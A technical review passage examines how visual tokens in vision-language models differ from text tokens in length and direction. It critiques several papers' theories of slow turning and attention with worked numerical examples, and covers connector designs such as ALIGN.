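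A connector can therefore produce vectors that fit features learned from text, although the ordinary loss doesn't lead it to do so. Shorter vectors alone would lower the added loss term, but they wouldn't explain the better matches. Kravets and colleagues also edited the visual tokens of selected patches by subtracting the direction of one text feature or adding that of another, which made the model describe a running dog as a running cat, for example. These edits worked better than comparable edits using features learned from images, by 35 percent for removing objects and 47 percent for replacing them. They provide causal evidence, which the cosine comparisons don't, but the evidence comes from models trained to have this alignment.

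A visual token can match an object that is in the image but outside the token's own patch. With CLIP and the smallest Gemma model, only 20 percent of the tokens that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within that object's bounding box, compared with 93 percent with DINOv2.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a small exploratory test on ordinary LLaVA-1.5. The test compares the most active 1 percent of features for images of an ImageNet class with those for text about the same class, and finds consistent overlap for most classes. This overlap would show shared content only if it were larger than the overlap between mismatched classes, such as images of dogs and text about trucks.

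### How one layer can look both merged and separate

An example shows how these measures can disagree about the same vectors. Suppose every hidden state at a late layer has a squared length of 100 and is the sum of three orthogonal parts. The first part, with squared length 50, is the same for all image and text states. The second, with squared length 5, depends only on modality and points in opposite directions for images and text. The third, with squared length 45, is content, which varies from token to token, and the content of images is unrelated to the content of text.

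The cosine between a visual token and a text token is then (50 − 5)/100, or 0.45. That is close to the median of 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision's last layers, even though the two tokens share no content. Averaging many tokens of each kind before taking the cosine removes the content and raises the result to (50 − 5)/(50 + 5), or 0.82. A researcher could conclude from either number that the modalities had largely merged.

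A linear probe could nevertheless separate images from text perfectly, because all images are at 2.2 and all text is at −2.2 along the direction that depends on modality. A three-dimensional plot might not show this separation. Modality accounts for a variance of only 5, so if three directions of content each have a variance of 6, the plot will show those three instead, and the two clouds can overlap completely.

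A plot can change in this way even if the gap doesn't shrink. The same difference between modalities could be the first principal component at an early layer, where the content varies less, but not at a later one. The merging that Suharitdamrong and colleagues saw in the final layers may be real, but plots can't show whether the gap shrank or the spread in other directions grew.

Differences between measures don't fully explain the different results. Averaging raises the cosine in the example, so Shukor and Cord's average vectors should give higher values than Serra and colleagues' separate tokens. But Shukor and Cord found a cosine of 0.15 for a LLaVA variant, while Serra and colleagues found a median of up to 0.5 for LLaVA-OneVision. Shukor and Cord kept their language model frozen, whereas LLaVA-OneVision's developers fine-tuned theirs on images, and the models also differ in encoder and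 data. Any of these differences could have changed how much the image and text representations have in common.

A direction shared by all late-layer states is a plausible reason for the rising cosine, because every state in the last layer is in a form that the unembedding matrix can turn into scores for words. To control for it, one can compare images with the wrong captions as well. If v and t are the vectors for N images and their captions at some layer, the useful quantity is

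$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(v_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(v_i, t_j)$$

In the example, matched and mismatched pairs both have a cosine of 0.45, so the difference is 0. If each image instead shared a third of its content with its own caption, matched pairs would have a cosine of 0.60 and the difference would be 0.15. Huang and colleagues came closest to this baseline when they used unrelated news text, which hardly changed their score.

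Neighbour overlap is another test of content. For each image, Serra and colleagues listed the 30 other images with the most similar hidden states and counted how many showed the same kind of animal. They also compared such lists with the captions' nearest neighbours in a separate text encoder. This overlap is high when images with similar states have similar captions, even if the image states and caption vectors are far apart or in different spaces.

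In LLaVA-OneVision, this overlap stays above 0.4 at all depths, so more than 12 of the 30 neighbours belong to the same class. With 100 equally common classes, the average by chance would be 0.3. The visual tokens therefore already group images by content in the early layers, where their median cosine with text is 0.2, and the grouping stays about as good as that cosine rises to 0.5. In Chameleon-7B, the overlap for the token at the end of the image also exceeds 0.4 after the first few layers, even though the model's image and text states remain nearly orthogonal.

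## Theory: why a long vector turns slowly

Visual tokens have longer vectors than text tokens in every model measured so far, and in most of those models they also change direction more slowly. Li and colleagues argue that the length causes the slow turning, and that slow turning weakens the model's use of the image. The first claim follows from simple geometry and a few assumptions about what the layers add to the vector. The second is much harder to show, and one step of the proof gives the opposite result when applied to their proposed remedy.

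### The turning angle

Each layer of a pre-norm model adds an update to a token's hidden state h. Let C be the length of the update and φ the angle between the update and h. The part of the update that lies along h has length C cos φ and changes only the length of h. The part at right angles to h has length C sin φ and turns it. The new state therefore extends |h| + C cos φ in the old direction and C sin φ across it, so the angle θ between the old state and the new one satisfies

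$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

Adding an update of length 5 at right angles to a token's vector turns the vector by 7 degrees if its length is 40, and by 79 degrees if its length is 1.

The formula holds for any two vectors, so no measurement could contradict it. The predictions come from four assumptions that Li and colleagues add to it:

1. Visual tokens are longer than text tokens. (The comparison case is a model in which the lengths are equal.)
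2. Within a layer, every token receives an update of the same length C.
3. Within a layer, every update makes the same angle φ with its token's state.
4. The part of the update that turns the token points in a random direction, with no direction favoured over its opposite.

If C and φ are the same for both tokens, the longer one always turns less.

The pre-norm design only partly justifies the assumption of equal update lengths. Normalization prevents the state's length from directly affecting the update, but the update can still depend on the state's direction, and visual and text tokens point in different directions.

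### Two tokens over 32 layers

An example with made-up numbers, not taken from Li and colleagues, shows what the formula implies over many layers. A visual token enters with length 40 and a text token with length 1. Each layer adds to each token an update of length 5, at right angles to both its current state and its input vector. By Pythagoras, each squared length grows by 25 per layer.

| After layer | Visual length | Text length | Ratio | Visual cosine with input | Text cosine with input |
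|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40.3 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 44.7 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 1.7 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Most of the difference in length disappears in the first layer, because a single update makes the text token five times as long. The difference in drift lasts much longer. After 32 layers, the visual token is less than twice as long as the text token, but it still points within 35 degrees of its input, while the text token is almost perpendicular to its own input.

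The cosine between neighbouring layers follows a different pattern. The next table adds a token that starts at length 5, close to the starting length of visual tokens in Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V.

| Layer | Starting length 40 | Starting length 5 | Starting length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.816 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
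| 32 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

The token that starts at length 5 differs clearly from the text token only in the first few layers. This agrees with the smaller difference in update rate that Li and colleagues observed in Kimi-VL and the GLM model. The example also implies that the difference should be largest in the first layers and shrink from there. If a model showed a large difference in its last layers, its initial norms would probably not be the main cause.

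### Comparison with measured models

The example resembles the frozen models of Krojer and colleagues, in which a visual token's cosine with its input often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers, while a text token's often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. The visual and text lengths also approach each other, as they do in LLaVA-1.5.

An update length of 5 may be somewhat low. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the norms of text tokens fed alone to Qwen3-VL-4B grew from 1.1 to between 20 and 34 within six blocks, which would take perpendicular updates of about 8 to 14 per block. The same model's visual tokens enter with a norm of 39.4, so updates of that size would leave them with a cosine of 0.76 to 0.89 to their inputs after six blocks. The formula therefore gives plausible values with realistic numbers, although a token fed alone may not receive typical updates.

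Other measurements don't fit the assumption of equal, perpendicular updates. Under that assumption, a token that starts longer stays longer, but Xie and colleagues found text tokens slightly longer than visual tokens in the final layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their input vectors falls from 0.96 to 0.10. Equal, perpendicular updates would lower it only to about 0.54, if 0.96 is the value after the first of the 28 layers.

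The theory allows C to vary between layers, so larger updates in later layers could explain the Qwen2-VL results. But it assumes that C is the same for images and text within a layer. Shanbhag and colleagues found a jump in text updates in PaliGemma, which would violate this assumption unless a few tokens with massive norms caused the jump.

A good fit also wouldn't show that length is the cause. If the layers added shorter updates to visual tokens, perhaps because the vision encoder had already put them in context, those tokens would turn slowly at any length. Separating the two explanations requires changing only the length. When Li and colleagues added a layer that shortened the visual tokens in their own model, the update rates of images and text moved closer together. This is better evidence for the turning-angle explanation than the comparison between models, but they also trained the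 model with the new layer, so more than the length changed.

### Whether a length gap drives images and text apart

Li and colleagues go on to argue that unequal lengths make visual and text tokens diverge faster. Let Θ be the angle between a visual token and a text token. If both turn in independent random directions, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\Theta^{(l+1)}] = \gamma\,\cos\Theta^{(l)}, \qquad \gamma = \cos\theta_{\mathrm{vis}}\cos\theta_{\mathrm{txt}}$$

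After a unit vector turns by θ, its component along its old direction is cos θ. The rest points in a random direction and adds nothing to the similarity on average, so each layer multiplies the expected similarity by γ.

Their lemma states that γ is largest when both tokens turn by the same angle. Writing t for the tangents of the two angles, the proof starts from

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2} = (1+t_{\mathrm{vis}}^2)(1+t_{\mathrm{txt}}^2) = 1 + t_{\mathrm{vis}}^2 + t_{\mathrm{txt}}^2 + t_{\mathrm{vis}}^2\,t_{\mathrm{txt}}^2$$

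If the product of the tangents is fixed, the last term is fixed too, and the sum of the two squares is smallest when they are equal. The algebra is correct, but the product is not fixed, because it changes with the length of the visual tokens.

Suppose C is 1 and the updates are perpendicular, so that each tangent in the first layer is 1 divided by the token's length. The last column below shows how much similarity remains after 32 such layers.

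| Visual length | Text length | Product of tangents | γ in the first layer | Similarity left after 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.707 | 0.17 |
| 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.025 | 0.976 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.0006 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The lemma compares the unequal pair with two tokens of length 6.3, which means shortening the visual token and lengthening the text token. But Li and colleagues' remedy only shortens the visual token, to about the length of a text token. Both tokens then have length 1, and γ falls from 0.707 to 0.5. In general, shortening a visual token makes it turn more and leaves the text token's angle unchanged, so γ can only fall, and under the paper's assumptions the remedy makes images and text diverge faster.

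Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the remedy improves benchmark results. Either the improvement has a different cause, or random turning is a poor description of trained layers. Independent evidence supports the second explanation. Because γ is never above 1, the theorem predicts that the expected similarity between images and text can never rise from one layer to the next, whatever their lengths. But Serra and colleagues found that the median cosine in LLaVA-OneVision rises from about 0.2 to 0.5.

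The assumption that updates point in random directions excludes learned convergence, such as a layer trained to move an image patch of a dog towards the word "dog" more often than away from it. But Li and colleagues also argue informally that a text token turns quickly to match the image, while a visual token turns too slowly to meet it. This would require learned updates that bring related tokens together.

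Such updates do support the informal argument. Suppose two tokens start at right angles to each other, and every layer adds the same vector of length 5 to both, at right angles to their starting directions. If the visual token starts at length 40 and the other at length 1, the cosine between them is 0.24 after two layers, 0.71 after eight and 0.97 after 32. If both start at length 1, it is already 0.99 after two layers. In this example, the visual token's greater length delays convergence, mainly in the early layers.

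The effect of a length gap between visual and text tokens depends on what the layers add. If the updates are random, a long visual token keeps more of its initial similarity to text than a short one would. If the updates pull related tokens together, a long visual token takes more layers to become similar to the related text. This delay would matter most if the early layers depend on the two kinds of token being similar.

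### From angles to attention

In the last step of the proof, Li and colleagues connect the angle to attention. An attention sublayer multiplies each normalized state by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

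Li and colleagues use the term "lag angle" for the extra angle that the length gap puts between related tokens. They argue that, for query and key weights of a limited size, the highest achievable score between related tokens is scaled down by the cosine of the lag angle. Scores for unrelated tokens stay near zero on average, so the softmax spreads attention more evenly and the relevant patch gets less of it.

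This step relies on the lemma, because the lag angle is positive only if the length gap speeds up divergence. The drop in the highest score may also be small. A lag of 30 degrees multiplies that score by 0.87, and increasing the combined query and key weights by 15 percent would make up for it. The weights would have to grow without bound, as Li and colleagues claim, only if the lag approached 90 degrees.

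Qi and colleagues measured how evenly text tokens spread their attention over the image, before and after normalizing LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and retraining the model. Their entropy score, which is higher when attention is more even, rose from 0.76 to 0.90 on their synthetic images, from 0.81 to 0.89 on COCO and from 0.80 to 0.90 on CV-Bench 2D, a benchmark that includes spatial questions. Under Li and colleagues' theory, removing the length gap should instead have made attention less even.

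In the examples Li and colleagues plot, attention moves to the relevant parts of the image after they shorten the visual tokens. Both findings can be right, because attention can become broader overall while its peak moves to the correct patch. Qi and colleagues describe their own attention maps in much this way. They also averaged over all text tokens, which can make attention look more even than it is for any single word. But their numbers don't support the claim that long visual tokens make attention diffuse.

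### Whether length drowns out position

Qi and colleagues suggest that long vectors could do harm in a different way, by suppressing information about where each patch lies. This would help explain why vision-language models recognize objects well but often confuse left and right.

LLaVA-1.5's language model encodes position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the sequence, so the attention score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Because the patches enter row by row, a patch's place in the sequence corresponds to its place in the image.

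A rotation doesn't change length, so the score is

$$s = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\psi}{\sqrt d}$$

where q and k are the query and key, d is their number of entries and ψ is the angle between them after the rotation. Qi and colleagues assume that queries and keys scale with the length of the embedding. A visual token 10 to 100 times as long as text would then produce scores 10 to 100 times as large and take nearly all the attention. To keep writing coherent text, they argue, the model must learn to reduce these scores drastically, which leaves visual tokens with low attention weights. They then differentiate the attention weight α of a visual token with respect to its angle:

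$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial\psi} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial\psi} - \sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial\psi}\right)$$

The whole expression is proportional to α. A token with a low weight therefore responds only weakly to a change in position.

Li and colleagues reply that a pre-norm model normalizes each state before it computes queries and keys, so the vectors that RoPE rotates no longer depend on the token's original length. They are right about the architecture, so the assumption behind the argument does not hold.

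Qi and colleagues also write that visual embeddings are much larger than positional embeddings, but RoPE adds no positional vector that a large token could outweigh. The original 2017 transformer did add one. Adding a positional vector of length 1 at right angles to a token of length 40 turns the token by only 1.4 degrees, and normalizing afterwards doesn't make that angle larger. But RoPE rotates long and short vectors in the same way. If keys were 40 times as long, a change in position would change the attention score 40 times as much.

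A low attention weight does not necessarily hide position either. Suppose a text token gives a patch on the left a weight of 0.3 and a patch on the right 0.1. If both weights fall to a tenth of these values, the text token receives less information from the image, but the left patch still counts three times as much as the right one.

The evidence that LLaVA-1.5 makes little use of patch order is stronger than the explanation. Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled the visual tokens after the connector and retested the model.

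| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.35 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA | 61.36 | 58.62 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.59 | 56.26 |

Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with fewer visual tokens, which they made by averaging. Going from 576 tokens to one reduced accuracy by at most 8.5 percent, but they acknowledge that these benchmarks may not need much spatial detail.

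Neither experiment shows that the norms are responsible. CLIP adds its own positional information before its first layer, so even after the shuffle, each output vector may still contain information about its patch's original position. A more direct test would be to shuffle the tokens in a model trained with normalized visual tokens. If large norms suppress positional information, shuffling should hurt that model's performance more than the original model's.

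Li and colleagues' attention maps suggest that position is not suppressed, at least in their model. Before the remedy, text tokens attended mostly to the bottom of the image, whose patches come last in the sequence and are therefore closest to the text. Li and colleagues attribute this to RoPE's tendency to favour nearby tokens. If they are right, position strongly affected attention even though the visual tokens had large norms.

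### Queries, keys and values after normalization

The reply by Li and colleagues shows that a token's input length doesn't carry over to its queries and keys. Visual and text tokens can still have queries and keys of different lengths, because the learned gain and the projection matrices applied after RMSNorm can stretch some directions more than others. For example, if a key matrix doubles one direction and halves another, two normalized vectors of length 64 can become keys of length 128 and 32.

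Su, Yang and colleagues (*OScaR*, 2026) found differences of this kind while studying how to compress the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture with the question "What is in this image?" and plotted the norms of each token's queries, keys and values. In the first layer, the norms were similar within each modality but differed substantially between images and text.

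The plot covers one input and doesn't show which step produces the difference. Qwen3 models normalize queries and keys, but not values, a second time just before the rotation. If Su and colleagues measured the norms after that second normalization, the remaining difference in queries and keys must come from the normalization's learned gain.

Su and colleagues also measured the error from storing keys and values with 2 bits per entry in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Qi and colleagues studied. For each key entry, a group of 32 tokens shares one range of values. The error for visual keys was 0.0245 in groups that contained only visual tokens and 0.0587 in groups that also contained text. So visual and text keys differ after normalization in this model too, though the difference could be in direction as well as length.

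For values, each token has its own ranges, and the error grows with the square of their width. The error was 0.41 for visual tokens and 0.65 for text, which suggests that the entries of visual values span a range about 20 percent narrower. If the 37-fold difference at LLaVA-1.5's input had carried over to values, the visual error should be far larger than the text error, at least in the early layers. This result supports Li and colleagues' main point. Some differences between images and text remain after normalization, but they are small compared with the gap at the input, and here they are in the opposite direction.

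These differences arise from direction and the learned weights rather than from the length of the visual tokens at the input, so they don't support the explanation by Qi and colleagues.

Attention sinks bear on the assumption that all tokens receive updates of the same length. An attention update starts as an average of value vectors, so its length depends on which tokens a position attends to. Su and colleagues describe sinks as tokens that attract a lot of attention but have values close to zero. An attention head that attends mostly to a sink therefore adds almost nothing to the state. If visual tokens attend to sinks more than text tokens do, they would receive shorter updates and turn slowly even without a large norm. Comparing the lengths of visual and text token updates at each layer would show whether this happens.

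### Ovis 2.5

Ovis 2.5 appears to contradict the theory. Li and colleagues report a norm of 64.00 for its visual vectors and 1.38 for its text embeddings, but the curves showing cosine similarity between neighbouring layers largely overlap for images and text. If the first layer added a perpendicular update of length 5, the cosine should be 0.997 for a vector of length 64 and 0.27 for one of length 1.38. For both to turn by the same angle, the visual token would need an update 46 times as long.

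Li and colleagues suggest that the model's discrete visual vocabulary may reduce the inertia of long vectors. But the turning angle depends only on the length of the state, the length of the update and the angle between them, not on whether the state came from a vocabulary or a connector. Within the theory, the vocabulary could reduce inertia only by changing the updates, which the theory assumes have the same length for all tokens in a layer.

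The norm of 64 may also describe a different vector from the one that enters the language model. It is the average length of a row in the table of visual words, whereas the visual token in the *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* is a weighted average of rows. If the rows still have roughly the random entries that they probably started with, they are nearly orthogonal, and a token with probabilities p has length

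$$\lVert v\rVert \approx 64\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This length can be far below 64, but only if the probabilities are spread over many words. If a patch gives one visual word a probability of one half, its vector has a length of at least 32, which is 23 times the text norm. A visual token can be as short as a text token only if no word has a probability above 2.2 percent. An even spread over about 70 words would reduce the ratio of visual to text norm to 5.6, the value for Kimi-VL, where Li and colleagues still saw a difference in update rates.

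Measuring the length of the visual tokens as they enter the first layer would show which explanation is right. If they are about as short as text embeddings, Ovis 2.5 has no length gap, and the theory predicts the matching update rates. If they are tens of times longer, the layers must be updating images and text differently, and a large norm at the input isn't enough to make a token turn slowly.

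## Training comparisons: what the connector learns

The theory of slow turning takes the length of a visual token as given. But the connector learns both the length and the direction of its outputs, using a loss that has no term for either. Researchers have studied what it learns by measuring a connector at several points during training and by training connectors under different conditions. The directions of visual tokens move towards those of text, and their lengths grew over training in the one study that tracked them.

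### How visual tokens become long

Visual tokens probably have large norms before training starts. By default, PyTorch draws each weight of a linear layer with n inputs uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the weights have variance 1/(3n). A layer with m outputs then multiplies the norm of its input by about √(m/(3n)).

The CLIP vectors that enter LLaVA-1.5's connector have 1,024 entries and a mean length of 28.7. With default random weights, their length would be about 33 after the connector's first layer, 19 after the nonlinear function and 11 after the second layer. If the developers used these defaults, the visual tokens were about ten times as long as text embeddings before training. After training, they are 37 times as long.

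Shukor and Cord observed such growth directly in their single-task models. They trained each connector, a small transformer, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). To explain the perceptual tokens' large norms, they measured the norms after every block of the language model at several epochs, and found that they increased significantly during training. Only the connector was changing, so its outputs must have caused the growth.

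They plot the minimum, median and maximum norm and the norm of the average vector, but don't list the values or explain the growth. The directions of the perceptual tokens also moved closer to those of text during training.

One possible cause is the normalization in the language model. Suppose the loss did not depend at all on the length of the visual tokens. Multiplying the connector's last weight matrix W by a constant would then leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient G would be at right angles to W. A training step of size η would always make W longer:

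$$\lVert W-\eta G\rVert^2=\lVert W\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert G\rVert^2$$

Larger weights produce longer visual tokens, so the tokens would grow even though being longer brought no benefit. In a real model this holds only approximately, because length still matters in the residual stream, the optimizer rescales the gradient before each step, and weight decay, if used, shrinks the weights.

The connector's outputs may also grow because length is useful. A long token keeps its direction through the frozen layers, so once the connector has found directions that the later layers can use, longer outputs may lower the loss further. Growth for this reason should slow once the loss stops improving, whereas growth from right-angled steps could continue. Most of the single-task models converged after a couple of epochs, so their later epochs could help distinguish the two explanations.

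Training doesn't always lengthen visual tokens. Li and colleagues added a LayerNorm with a gain that initially made visual tokens as long as text tokens. The average gain doubled in the first stage of training, from about 0.02 to 0.04, whereas a gain that started at 1 fell by 4 percent. Even after doubling, the smaller gain was only a twenty-fourth of the larger one, so the starting point affected the final length far more than training did.

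### Direction forms first at the input

Krojer and colleagues studied the direction of visual tokens rather than their length. They retrained the connector between CLIP and a frozen OLMo-7B from scratch, saved it at four points and applied LatentLens to each version. The table gives the share of interpretable visual tokens for each version.

| Training step | Examples seen | Layers 0 and 1 | Layers 2 to 31 |
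|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

After 8 percent of training, two thirds of the visual tokens already had fitting words at the input and in the first layer, compared with 17 percent deeper in the model. By step 6,000, the share was about 75 percent throughout the model. The slightly lower values at the end of training are probably noise, since each layer's score comes from only 100 patches.

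The language model was frozen, so any change between steps 1,000 and 6,000 must have come from the connector's outputs. Krojer and colleagues suggest that alignment forms where visual tokens enter the residual stream and later propagates to deeper layers, but those layers could not have learned to carry it further.

An increase in the length of the visual tokens during training would produce this pattern. At step 1,000, the tokens matched text at the input but lost the match within the next few layers, so those layers must have changed their directions considerably. In the finished frozen models, visual tokens turn only slowly. If the layers after layer 1 add vectors with a combined length of 20 at right angles to a token's starting direction, the token's cosine with that direction falls to 0.45 for a token of length 10, but only to 0.89 for one of length 40. A connector that first found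 suitable directions and then lengthened its outputs would therefore give a high score at the input first and in the deeper layers later.

The connector could also have changed the visual tokens' directions, causing the frozen layers to add different updates. Measuring the norms at the four saved points would help distinguish the two explanations.

Visual tokens were still longer than text tokens in all nine models at the end of training. A connector can therefore learn word-like directions and still leave a large gap in length.

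### What the alignment depends on

Krojer and colleagues also retrained the OLMo and CLIP combination, changing one thing at a time. The last column of the table shows the average number of a token's five nearest words that matched the original model's.

| Change in training | Interpretable tokens | Same nearest words, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
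| Linear connector instead of three layers | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0 |
| Top-or-bottom task, language model trained | 42.1% | 0 |

The seed sets the connector's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing it replaced half of the nearest words, usually with words of similar meaning, but left the share of interpretable tokens almost unchanged. So the training data don't determine a single correct position for each patch, and many connectors do about equally well. The overlap of 2.5 between seeds is the right baseline for the other rows. A linear connector, with an overlap of 2.1, changed the nearest words only slightly more than a new seed did.

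The visual tokens are therefore word-like even without the connector's extra layers. A linear map can rotate and stretch the encoder's space, but it must apply the same transformation to dogs and chairs. For it to work this well, CLIP's features must already be arranged in much the same way as some of OLMo's text states. This is less surprising for CLIP than it would be for DINOv2, because CLIP learned from captions. Running the same test with DINOv2 would show whether an encoder trained without text has a similar arrangement.

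The amount of text in each caption also made little difference. The full captions average 167 words in nine sentences, and cutting them to the first sentence lowered the share by 2.5 points. But Huang and colleagues found that the Modality Integration Rate clearly improved with longer captions. That score also depends on the length and spread of the token vectors, which could explain the difference, but their study used different models and data.

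The top-or-bottom task, in which the model only had to answer "Where is [OBJECT]?" with "top" or "bottom", had by far the largest effect. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points, and none of the nearest words matched the original ones, even though the loss was still next-token prediction. The form of the loss is therefore not enough to produce word-like visual tokens, because the text that the model has to predict also matters.

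The connector may have kept the identity of the objects even though the answers didn't name them. It processes the image without seeing the question, so the visual tokens would have to encode which object is where for the model to answer about any object. The model may have stored this information in directions that don't resemble words. Or it may have guessed from the question alone, since a ceiling is usually at the top of a picture and a floor at the bottom. Testing its accuracy on objects in unusual places would distinguish these explanations.

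Training the language model raised the share by 5.5 percentage points. Before the experiment, Krojer and colleagues thought the share might fall, because a language model that adapts to images might no longer need word-like inputs. They also thought it might rise, because the language model might act as an extension of the connector and make alignment easier. The result favours the second explanation, but the rise is small for a test on 100 patches per layer.

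Shukor and Cord provide some independent support. They found that the cosine similarity between image and text was higher in LLaVA-1.5, which trains its language model, than in their variant that keeps it frozen. Among the frozen variants, the similarity was higher with the initial caption stage than without it. It was also higher with LLaVA's usual connector than with a transformer that pools the patches into fewer vectors, though that comparison also changes the number of visual tokens.

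### Whether text embeddings grow to compensate

When the language model also trains, the text embeddings can grow, which could narrow the gap too. The table below shows more of Li and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen language models with their vision-language versions, all with about 7 billion parameters.

| Embedding norm | Qwen2 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the table | 0.691 | 0.682 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
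| "s" | 0.907 | 0.907 | 1.030 | 1.165 |
| "áveis" (a Portuguese word ending) | 1.027 | 1.005 | 1.120 | 1.175 |
| Marker for the start of an image | | 2.459 | | 1.400 |
| Marker for the end of an image | | 2.332 | | 2.152 |

The average text norm rose only in Qwen2.5-VL, although Li and colleagues write that text norms increased in both vision-language models to compensate for the gap.

That increase is also too small to compensate for much. At best, it lowered the ratio of visual to text norm from 71 to 63.

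Further training could lengthen text embeddings even without a gap to compensate for. The argument about right-angled steps applies to them too, because the language model normalizes text and visual tokens in the same way. Qwen2.5-VL may have trained for longer than Qwen2-VL, or with larger steps. Li and colleagues also used the instruction-tuned language models as the baseline, which may not be the versions that multimodal training started from. Training the same language model on text alone for equally long would show how much of the increase is due to images.

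The markers are more striking because they are the two longest vectors in both vision-language models. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model uses large magnitudes to accommodate long visual tokens. But the markers' training could also explain their length. They began as unused or zero vectors, at least in Qwen2.5, so they had to change more than the vectors for established words, and they were updated in more training steps because they appear with every image.

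Frequency can't be the full explanation, because the two markers occur equally often but have different lengths in Qwen2.5-VL. The end marker might have a special role, like the end-of-image token in Chameleon, because it comes after the visual tokens and can attend to them. But that wouldn't explain why the start marker is slightly longer in Qwen2-VL. A direct test would be to train one model with ordinary visual tokens and another with visual tokens rescaled to the length of text tokens. If each marker reached the same length in both models, its length would not be a response to the gap between visual and text tokens.

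### Connectors that mix text embeddings

Developers can build the connector so that its outputs can't have larger norms than text embeddings, rather than leaving the norms to training. The simplest way is to make each visual token a weighted average of the language model's existing text embeddings.

*LangBridge* (2025) proposes a connector that expresses an image as a combination of text embeddings. The idea comes partly from studying ordinary connectors, for which the paper reports high cosine similarities between visual tokens and the embeddings of related words. The paper concludes that visual tokens lie within the text embedding space, but cosine similarity can't establish that because it ignores length.

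Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, developed a connector of this kind for reading documents, which they call ALIGN. It works in three steps. First, a matrix W₁ maps the encoder's vector f to the size of the text embeddings. A second matrix W₂ then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, the connector averages the text embeddings with these weights:

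$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_2\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(W_1 f))\big),\qquad v=\sum_i p_i e_i$$

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i and v is the visual token. W₂ starts as a copy of the language model's unembedding matrix, so the scores should relate to words from the beginning.

A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert v\rVert\le\sum_i p_i\lVert e_i\rVert\le\max_i\lVert e_i\rVert$$

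The longest text embedding in Qwen2.5-7B has a norm of 1.12, so no weighted average of its embeddings can have a larger norm. For Ovis 2.5, which averages the rows of its own visual table, the corresponding limit is about 64.

v lies in the convex hull of the text embeddings, the smallest convex shape that contains all of them. Masry and colleagues argue that this keeps visual tokens in a region that the language model can interpret. But text training gives the model only the individual embeddings, which are isolated points, so a mixture of them can lie inside the hull and still be unlike any input from training.

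### How long a mixture is

As with Ovis 2.5, a mixture can be much shorter than the vectors in it. The table below gives estimates of its length, assuming that all text embeddings have a norm of 1.09, as in Llama-3.2-3B, and a cosine of 0.04 with one another, the average given earlier for language tokens. The last column shows the cosine between two visual tokens that mix entirely different words.

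| Words with equal weight | Length of the visual token | Cosine with another visual token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

If a connector builds each visual token by mixing many word embeddings, the token approaches the average of the whole vocabulary, which has a small norm and is the same for every patch. A visual token can have the full norm of a word embedding only if it nearly copies one. This kind of connector could therefore replace visual tokens whose norms are too large with tokens whose norms are too small, and place them in a much narrower cone of directions than usual.

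ALIGN seems to mix many words. Masry and colleagues ran 100 document images through the connector and averaged the weights over all patches. The highest average weight of any word was 0.0118, so they concluded that the distribution is dense. The average alone doesn't prove this, because it would also be spread out if each patch copied a single word but different patches copied different words. The second LayerNorm is better evidence because, before its learned gain, it gives the 128,000 scores a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest weight for any single patch is then about 0.0004. A large learned gain or a few extreme scores could still concentrate the weights, so measured lengths of the visual tokens would be more reliable than this estimate.

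Unlike LLaVA's visual tokens, very short ones would lose most of their original direction after one large update. Adding an update of length 5 at right angles to a token of length 0.22 gives a vector whose cosine with the original token is only 0.04. The first attention sublayer could still use the original token, but little of it would remain for later ones unless the update preserved its content.

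### What ALIGN gains and what it may lose

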